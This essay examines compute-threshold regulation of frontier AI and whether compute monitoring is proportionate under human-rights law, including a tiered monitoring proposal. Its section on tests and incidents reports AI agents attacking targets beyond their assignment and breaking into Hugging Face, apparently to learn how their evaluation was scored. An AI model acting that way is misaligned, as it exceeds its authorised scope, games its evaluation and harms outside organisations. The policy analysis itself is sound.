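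The number of companies matters more for proportionality than the number of models. The mid-2025 list had nearly three models per developer. At that ratio, 30 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 11 companies, close to the roughly 15 that the US Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover. A reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP is therefore still narrow. It may also be the only reliable way to learn which companies exceed the threshold, because Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold the model and dataset sizes that outsiders use to estimate compute.

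### Whether these are the right companies

A threshold that covers few companies helps a government's case only if those companies are the ones likely to cause the harm. The link between training compute and danger has weakened for several reasons.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the slow rate, or after about seven months at the fast one.

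Developers also now rely much more on later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first and longest stage, used 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind. California and New York count the later stages towards the total, so developers cannot stay below the threshold by shifting compute to them.

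No such law counts inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari points out that letting a finished model reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best, can change how dangerous it is without more training.

A training-compute threshold can also miss distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, worries that companies could escape SB 53 by distilling their own large models. That seems only partly right, because a company that trained a teacher above 10^26 FLOP would still be a frontier developer under the law, although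 it might not have to publish a report on the student. A company that distilled someone else's model could escape the law entirely.

A small group can also start from a model whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to Ansari. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which about 320 H100s could perform in 90 days.

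Thresholds can also cover companies that have little to do with the danger. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the law counted Alibaba's training compute, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer. Airbnb could not easily check whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. Airbnb would have a fairly good argument that Alibaba's compute should not count, since the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". But under that reading, companies that build powerful products on open models could avoid the law.

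The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Ansari quotes, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy but argue it is still the best first filter because it correlates with a model's abilities, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look.

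This is a good defence of a short annual form, which is a small burden on a harmless developer. But if crossing the threshold only identifies models worth a closer look, it is not evidence that any of them is dangerous, and it cannot by itself justify telemetry or code inspection.

### Fixed, rising and falling lines

A fixed FLOP threshold becomes less selective over time, like the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, a duty that applied to one known model in early 2025 will apply to more than 200 by 2030, many of them far behind the frontier. A court that accepted the duty because it was narrow might not accept it again.

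Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold and requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. California officials must give the legislature their first annual advice on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027.

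A compute threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of companies it covers small. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests raising it whenever a generation of models turns out not to be dangerous. This works well as long as each generation proves harmless, because nobody needs reports on harmless abilities, even after small developers acquire them. But if a generation proves dangerous, the threshold has to start falling, because each year other developers could reach the same abilities with less compute.

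As a training-compute threshold falls, it soon covers ordinary users of computing. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A state that kept lowering its threshold would monitor more people each time, while its chance of finding the dangerous run fell.

Even if the legal limit on training compute is high, officials may need to monitor smaller training runs to catch violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals on verifying international AI agreements. Three of them set both a limit on training compute and a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins, and in all three the lower threshold is a hundredth of the limit. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it from 10^22. It would also regulate clusters of 16 or more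 H100s. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days. At Sastry and colleagues' price, that run would cost around $10,000, so the rules would reach many university laboratories.

Epoch AI's counts give a rough idea of how many more developers would be exposed if monitoring started below the legal threshold. In 2025 it knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. Lowering the line from 10^25 to 10^23 would have covered about ten times as many published models, plus an unknown number of jobs that never produced one. A government that defends monitoring as narrow should therefore state how many customers' records it will collect, as well as how many developers are above the legal line.

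### Thresholds based on the developer

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that compute is a poor trigger because it is a cost that developers try to reduce even when no law applies. Banking law often uses a company's size instead, and few companies want to shrink. Revenue is also easy to check, and a company usually knows before training whether its revenue exceeded the limit the previous year, which helps satisfy the legality requirement.

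New York first defined large developers by what they spent on compute. A developer qualified if it spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature then replaced this test with California's revenue test. The table applies the different tests to five hypothetical developers.

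| Developer | EU: 10^25 FLOP | California and New York: 10^26 FLOP | Revenue test for the heavier state duties | New York's original spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with $5 billion in revenue, training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales, training with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
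| Travel company with $10 billion in revenue, lightly fine-tuning a very large open model | Probably not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Firm of 20 people distilling a strong model with 10^24 FLOP | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| University group training with 10^23 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

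The revenue test performs worst on the start-up, which could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still face only the lighter duties. A test of annual spending on AI development would cover the start-up and exclude the travel company, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as development. Curl similarly suggests counting all the compute behind a model but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

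None of the size tests covers the 20-person firm. California's legislature accepted this gap when it passed SB 53, declaring that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This choice is defensible under the human-rights test because the state does not have to monitor small developers before it has evidence that they are dangerous.

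A size test protects small companies better than it protects the individuals connected with large ones. New York's act requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. The developer's FLOP total cannot justify collecting those names, so the state would need a separate reason.

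## Evidence of catastrophic AI risk and how much of it proportionality demands

Crossing a compute threshold does not show that a model is dangerous, so a government that wants more than a short form needs separate evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe and that monitoring compute would help prevent one. The available evidence includes a laboratory experiment, tests of what models can do, real incidents, companies' warnings about their own products, and forecasts. It shows fairly well that AI systems can do dangerous things, but it provides much less information about how likely they are to kill large numbers of people.

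### A randomised trial of laboratory novices

The best-designed study concerns skills needed to make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the other half could use only the internet.

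The main outcome was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

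Other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members learned to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could be zero. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

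The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about 2026 models, and it did not test trained biologists, whom AI might help more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of newer models.

Even a large effect would not have strongly supported monitoring chips, because a novice gets this kind of help by chatting with a finished model, which uses very little compute. It would have better supported safety filters and a requirement that developers report test results before release.

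### Tests, incidents and companies' own warnings

Capability tests can keep up with new models better than an eight-week trial can. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out a 32-step attack. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

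A later test by the institute is more relevant to fears that people could lose control of AI. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment unprompted in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3 per cent. Such tests show what a model can do in a given setting, but not how often anyone will create that setting or how much damage would follow.

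AI failures have happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them.

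These events make loss of control hard to dismiss, but they fell far short of a catastrophe, and a handful of cases cannot show how likely a much worse event is. They also give only limited support to the case for compute monitoring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. A regulator with workload telemetry would have seen an ordinary job at a company it already knew about, so it would probably not have identified the source any sooner. A duty to keep detailed logs of what agents do and to report incidents promptly would have been more useful.

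Companies also report whether their models cross danger thresholds they set themselves. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber-security, the highest in its safety framework. In June, Anthropic said that without safeguards, its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

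Developers know their models better than outsiders do, and a warning that forces a company to restrict a product is more credible than a reassurance. But each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. Some risk declarations are precautionary, as when OpenAI treated an earlier model as "High" risk in February 2026 without being sure it was. A "Critical" label is a good reason for a regulator to ask for the test results behind it, which an independent expert could then check.

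### Forecasts and how far apart they are

Only forecasts directly estimate the probability of catastrophe, and they disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, put it at about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

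The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

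Forecasts about timing are no more settled. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all mental work by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a differently defined "general AI system" in 2032. The institute thinks recent test results show that the experts are underestimating progress.

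These surveys are decent evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they give little support to any particular probability. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, and no forecaster has a track record on questions about the end of civilisation.

### What the duty to protect life requires

Governments might argue that human-rights law requires monitoring rather than merely permitting it, because Article 2 of the European Convention obliges states to protect life. The leading case is *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family complained that the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk"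 to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps. It also said that the duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities.

The family in *Osman* lost. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English judge who described the degree of risk in that case as very high. Disputed forecasts of an AI disaster would fall far short of it because they identify neither a victim nor a date.

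The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible about proof when dangerous activities threaten whole populations. Its January 2025 judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* concerned the "Land of Fires" near Naples, where criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste for decades. Italy argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any one person's illness. The court replied that a lack of scientific certainty did not remove the duty to protect, because an important part of that duty was to investigate the risk. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by failing to investigate.

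Heri (2025) notes the judgment's "risk-based approach to causality". Supporters of compute monitoring could reasonably rely on it to argue that a government should find out what frontier developers are doing before anyone can prove that a catastrophe is coming.

The comparison has limits, though. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the court still required a "real and imminent" risk, and Italy had plenty of warning. Its parliament heard about the dumping and rising cancer rates in the 1990s, and in 2011 the US Navy took precautions to protect its own staff in the area. Nobody doubted that the waste was there or that dioxins can cause cancer. The uncertainty was about which people the waste had made ill, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from advanced AI exists at all.

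Climate change is closer in scale. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about it. The court held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on their lives and health. It ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated that article, according to its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

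The article that limits surveillance can also require a state to protect people from a distant and widespread danger. But the European Court of Human Rights relied on what it called compelling scientific evidence, including findings from an international panel of climate scientists that stated how confident it was in each. Switzerland had not undermined that evidence, and states had already accepted in climate treaties that they must act. No comparable scientific agreement or treaty exists for AI catastrophe.

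None of these cases authorises surveillance. A state with a duty to protect life can choose how to do so, but its measures must still respect other people's rights. In *Osman*, the court said the police must respect the limits in Article 8, and it declined to criticise them for not searching the teacher's home when they reasonably believed they lacked enough suspicion. In *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021), about a father who killed his son, it held that the authorities must assess the risk on their own initiative and that protective measures must be proportionate to the risk they find.

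The measures the court recommended to Italy were also fairly mild. Its summary, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), lists a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. These would monitor pollution and inform residents rather than collect information from them. The closest equivalent for AI would be public reporting of safety tests and incidents.

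A state needs less evidence to be allowed to act than to be obliged to act. Parliament could lawfully require annual reports from developers, for example, even if no court would have ruled against it for doing nothing. The more a measure intrudes, the more evidence the state needs to justify it. Among the stricter tests, the EU Court requires a threat that is at least foreseeable before a state stores everyone's traffic data, and the 2013 principles require a high probability of a specific threat.

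### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to set out how judges weigh gravity, intrusion and uncertain evidence together. Under the two rules in his *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more important its purpose must be and the more certain the facts behind it must be.

He combines these rules in a formula. For compute monitoring, it gives the weight of privacy relative to safety:

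weight of privacy = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line concerns privacy and the bottom line concerns safety. *I*₁ is how seriously the monitoring interferes with privacy, and *I*₂ is how much safety would suffer without the monitoring. Each can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *W* is how important each principle is apart from the particular case. *R* is how reliable the factual claims on each side are, and is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

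If the result is above 1, privacy prevails and the measure is unlawful. If it is below 1, safety prevails. A result of exactly 1 leaves the choice to the legislature.

Suppose safety would suffer gravely without monitoring, so *I*₂ is 4. Suppose also the two principles are equally important in general, so *W* cancels out, and the interference with privacy is certain, so *R*₁ is 1. The result then depends on how intrusive the measure is and how good the evidence is.

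| Interference with privacy | Evidence not evidently false (1/4) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Reliable evidence (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1: tie | 1/2: safety prevails | 1/4: safety prevails |
| Moderate (2) | 2: privacy prevails | 1: tie | 1/2: safety prevails |
| Serious (4) | 4: privacy prevails | 2: privacy prevails | 1: tie |

Requiring a short report from developers is a minor interference, so a legislature could do it on the weakest evidence. Reading customers' code or prompts is a serious interference and would need reliable evidence. Collecting monthly telemetry on thousands of customers probably falls between the two.

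Alexy tests the formula on a German judgment on the cannabis ban. The Constitutional Court accepted that the legislature's evidence was uncertain but plausible, which makes *R*₂ 1/2. Because the court upheld the ban, the result cannot have been above 1. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the court must therefore have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty (2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1).

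The formula is useful mainly because it shows what a government has to prove. *I*₂ is the loss that would follow from leaving out this measure, not the size of the catastrophe. *R*₂ covers both the claim that the danger is real and the claim that monitoring would help. Good evidence that a model can attack a network does little to justify a telemetry law if nobody has shown that telemetry would reveal such a model.

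### Why the numbers only put judgments in order

The numbers could easily mislead a legislature that took them for measurements. Alexy says the formula's real premises are judgments about seriousness and reliability, which nobody can measure on a continuous scale. A serious interference scores 4 because it is worse than a moderate one, though nobody has found it to be twice as bad.

The result can depend on the scale. Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for an extremely serious one. If an AI catastrophe scores 256 and the evidence is still worth only 1/4, the product is 64, which is the score of an interference at the lower end of the serious range. The same weak evidence that could justify only a light measure on the simple scale would justify a serious one on this scale. A finer scale for evidence could reverse that result.

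The assumption that both principles are equally important matters just as much. Alexy says that the right to life weighs more in general than freedom of action. If life has a weight of 4 and privacy a weight of 1, a serious interference with privacy based on the weakest evidence scores (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1, which is a tie. A legislature could then have officials read everyone's prompts based on a claim that is only "not evidently false".

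The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, thought that there were no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges weigh them arbitrarily or out of habit. *Una vez más*, a more recent paper on the formula, accepts Alexy's two rules but argues that they only limit what a legislature may choose, whereas the formula uses them to decide which side wins. That criticism is fair, and for compute monitoring the rules are more useful than the arithmetic. A minister who wants a more intrusive measure should have to bring better evidence, whatever numbers anyone assigns.

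### Precaution against catastrophe

Some writers think that this demand for evidence is a mistake when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds a cautious version of this view. He argues that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it can be reasonable to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that the precaution isn't too burdensome and doesn't create comparable dangers. He rejects "better safe than sorry" as a general rule, because precautions bring risks of their own and the rule would forbid those too.

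This argument supports cheap and reversible measures quite well. An annual report from 15 companies costs little, and its worst outcome is a leak. The argument is much weaker for permanent monitoring of everyone who rents chips, because a later government could use the system against its opponents.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed in their effects, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If such a technology were cheap and easy to use, a few malicious people among billions would be enough to cause that destruction. Bostrom concludes that such a world might survive only with extremely effective policing, and imagines everyone wearing a device that films them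 constantly. He does not recommend building this system now, and acknowledges that it could enable tyranny.

Compute monitoring looks attractive compared with the system Bostrom imagines, as long as a state can watch a few dozen buildings and leave everyone else alone. But as dangerous abilities came to need less compute, a government that relied on Bostrom's argument would move towards that system, so it should say in advance where it would stop.

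In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with house fires, and no theory equivalent to the physics that astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at predicting events this rare.

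The criticism that risk estimates are unreliable is persuasive against any law that depends on a number. If a government said that telemetry was proportionate because the risk was 5 per cent, a court would be right to ask where the figure came from. But an unreliable estimate does not show that the risk is low, and a government sometimes has to decide before good evidence exists. The criticism is weak against measures that would be reasonable whether the true figure was 0.1 or 10 per cent.

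It also answers only part of the worry about enormous stakes. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, and a measure would halve that chance. The measure would save 4,000 lives on average, which looks like enough to justify almost any loss of privacy. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could defend any measure this way, without ever needing better evidence.

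Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of victims also counts against surveillance. There may be a one in a million chance that a monitoring system helps a dictator take permanent control, which would harm as many people and their descendants as an AI catastrophe would. Nobody can say which probability is larger, so this calculation can't show whether surveillance is justified.

Human-rights law avoids this problem because, however grave the danger, it also applies other tests, such as whether the measure works and whether a milder one would do. Mass reading of prompts would therefore face serious objections even if everyone agreed the stakes were immense.

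### Monitoring as a way to learn about the danger

The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that some kinds of monitoring would produce better evidence. Suppose that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and that safeguards costing $20 billion would prevent it. Suppose also that experts are evenly divided between a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster and a 5 per cent chance. The average is 2.55 per cent, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $25.5 billion. That is more than the safeguards cost, so the government should buy them.

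If the government could first find out which experts were right, it would buy the safeguards if the chance was 5 per cent and accept an expected loss of $1 billion if it was 0.1 per cent. Its average cost would fall from $20 billion to $10.5 billion, so the information is worth up to $9.5 billion, even though it doesn't prevent any harm itself.

This argument fits the law fairly well, since *Cannavacciuolo* made investigating the risk a central part of the duty to protect life. Even some sceptics could accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies based on speculative probabilities, but their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that governments should prioritise gathering evidence about AI's risks.

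But information has this value only if it could change the decision. A harmless model and a dangerous one can have the same FLOP total, so that figure would not help the government choose between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Safety test results and honest reports of incidents like those of July 2026 might help. Telemetry can answer other questions, such as how fast the largest training runs are growing or whether developers declare all of them. On the whole, the case for learning supports reports about models more than closer observation of chips.

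In *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2019) says that surveillance is proportionate if it does at least as much good as harm, compared with what would have happened without it. On his account, information counts as a good only if whoever collects it uses it to make better decisions, and false conclusions drawn from it count as a harm.

He also argues that proportionality depends on what actually happens, not on what seemed probable beforehand. On this view, officials who watch an innocent person for good reasons have acted disproportionately, though nobody should blame them. A court reviewing a new law can't apply this standard, because it has to decide on the evidence available at the time. But the standard is a good guide for later reviewers, who should ask what anyone learned from the monitoring and which decisions it changed.

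Without such a review, the argument from learning could justify almost as much monitoring as the argument from enormous stakes, because a regulator can always learn something more by collecting more data, and could defend even reading every prompt as research. A statute that relies on this argument should therefore name the question the monitoring is meant to answer and the decision that depends on it. For example, it might require two years of reports on safety tests to decide whether licensing is necessary. If the reports showed no dangerous abilities, or could not settle the question, the government would need a different reason to keep collecting them.

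## Proposals that tie the level of monitoring to the evidence of danger

A legislature could write a monitoring law that starts with light reporting, allows more revealing measures only once defined evidence of danger appears, and withdraws them when that evidence weakens. The EU Court takes a similar approach to traffic data, allowing general retention only during a serious threat and for a limited time. No government appears to have tried such a scheme on compute, so even a coherent proposal remains untested in practice.

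### Where the idea comes from

The basic structure of these proposals, often called an if-then commitment, comes from AI developers' safety policies. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. When Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, it described its own policy as a way to evaluate and reduce risks as its models become more capable, and said other leading developers had adopted similar approaches. But companies can rewrite these policies, so a monitoring law would need triggers that developers cannot change.

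The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a model for the time limit. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee, and then issue temporary recommendations to states. These expire automatically after three months unless the WHO extends them, for up to three months at a time. The recommendations are only advice, so a binding order to hand over records would need stronger checks.

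A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP alone and ban those above 10^24. The treaty's technical body could examine all the training code and data for a run between those limits, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

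These levels depend on the size of a training run, but evidence can change them. The technical body would test models from the monitored range and use the results to revise the thresholds. It could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities. If delay would endanger security, the body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

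Relaxing the treaty would be much harder. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the limits until certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of making AI systems safe. Monitoring would therefore continue until someone produced evidence of safety, whereas human-rights law expects the state to keep producing evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous.

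They also sketch a gradual route to the treaty, beginning with voluntary declarations about chips and data centres. Political will would drive the move from one stage to the next. A government on this route could increase monitoring because voters had become more worried, even if it had learned nothing new about the danger.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets a more specific threshold for government action. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could stop the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department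 could ask for a halt, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide.

The draft became public on 16 October 2026, and many advocates of AI regulation thought its threshold for government action was far too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft would exclude AI-powered fraud and any model likely to kill only a few people. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

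The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin called the bar "absurdly high" in comments that thezvi reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He pointed out that Commerce would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Both requirements resemble ordinary steps in the human-rights test. His stronger objection is that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

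Past incidents suggest that the government would rarely use the power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The comparison is slightly inexact because the draft requires an imminent risk, not actual damage. A harmless near miss could in principle be enough, but it would be hard to prove from one that a catastrophe was imminent.

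Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. In his statement, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the harm figures came from California law and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. The figures are not unusual in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills generally set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as disrupted infrastructure and violated rights.

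The worry about abuse has some basis. According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two of its models, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and added that even someone who took safety seriously might want a weaker shutdown power if they distrusted the executive branch. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, so it might not have prevented the June suspension.

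Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company would change the draft. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline for legislation. It would let the government block training or use when a model's abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). This trigger is more practical because evaluators can test a model's abilities more easily than they can forecast deaths.

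Anthropic's draft covers when the state may halt a model, but does not authorize the state to monitor compute. A monitoring law could reasonably use a lower trigger, because requesting records usually intrudes less than halting a model, and monitoring is meant to reveal a danger before it becomes imminent. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists critical safety incidents that could serve as triggers, such as theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Officials could establish that such an event had happened without predicting how many people it might kill.

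### A four-level illustration

The table shows how a statute might combine these ideas. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers are only examples.

| Level | Evidence required | Measures allowed | Who authorises | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dated assessment that frontier models could plausibly become dangerous | Developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP, safety tests and incidents | Legislature | Two years | The legislature does not renew it |
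| 2 | Independent tests that find a dangerous ability, or a serious incident such as loss of control | Billing totals and identity checks for customers who could train a similar model | Independent tribunal | Six months | Safeguards work, or the checks no longer help |
| 3 | Specific signs of an undeclared run at a named site | A power meter outside the site, then chip-level telemetry if the meter cannot settle the question | Independent tribunal | 90 days | The regulator identifies the run or finds none |
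| 4 | Strong evidence that a named project is building the dangerous ability | Inspection of that project's code and training data, but not users' prompts | Judge | 30 days | Inspectors answer the question in the order |

The measures reveal more at each level but cover fewer people. At every renewal, the regulator would have to show both that the danger remained and that the measure helped detect it. Level 2 might therefore end even though the danger had grown. For example, if better algorithms let thousands of small users train a similar model, checks on a few large customers would no longer find most of the people able to train one.

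### A fictional case

In March, an independent evaluator finds that a new model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer has already reported the training run under Level 1. The regulator now has a reason to learn who else could train such a model, and the tribunal approves Level 2 for six months.

By May, cloud providers have identified 14 customers with enough compute. Thirteen have either declared their training runs or need the chips to run popular AI services. The other is a shell company that rents 40,000 H100 chips at one site and has declared nothing. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks.

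The tribunal approves Level 3 monitoring for that site. On three random days in June, a power meter records the regular rise and fall that training produces. The regulator still cannot move to Level 4, because an undeclared training run may be harmless. In July, an employee reports that the training data include thousands of recorded break-ins, and a judge allows an inspection.

The inspectors find that the company is training a model to recognise attacks, and tests show that the model cannot carry them out. They leave after 12 days and delete their copies of the data. The company pays a fine for failing to declare the run, and the regulator removes the power meter. By September, the first developer has fixed its safeguards and the hospitals have repaired the flaws in their software. The tribunal refuses to renew Level 2, so only the Level 1 reports continue, and the providers delete the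 identity files they collected for Level 2.

### Who certifies the evidence

Tying monitoring to evidence of danger depends on an honest and competent evaluator. Developers control access to their models, and a developer that finds a dangerous ability would bring more monitoring on itself and its competitors, so it might avoid looking closely. A regulator has an incentive to find danger if alarming findings give it more power.

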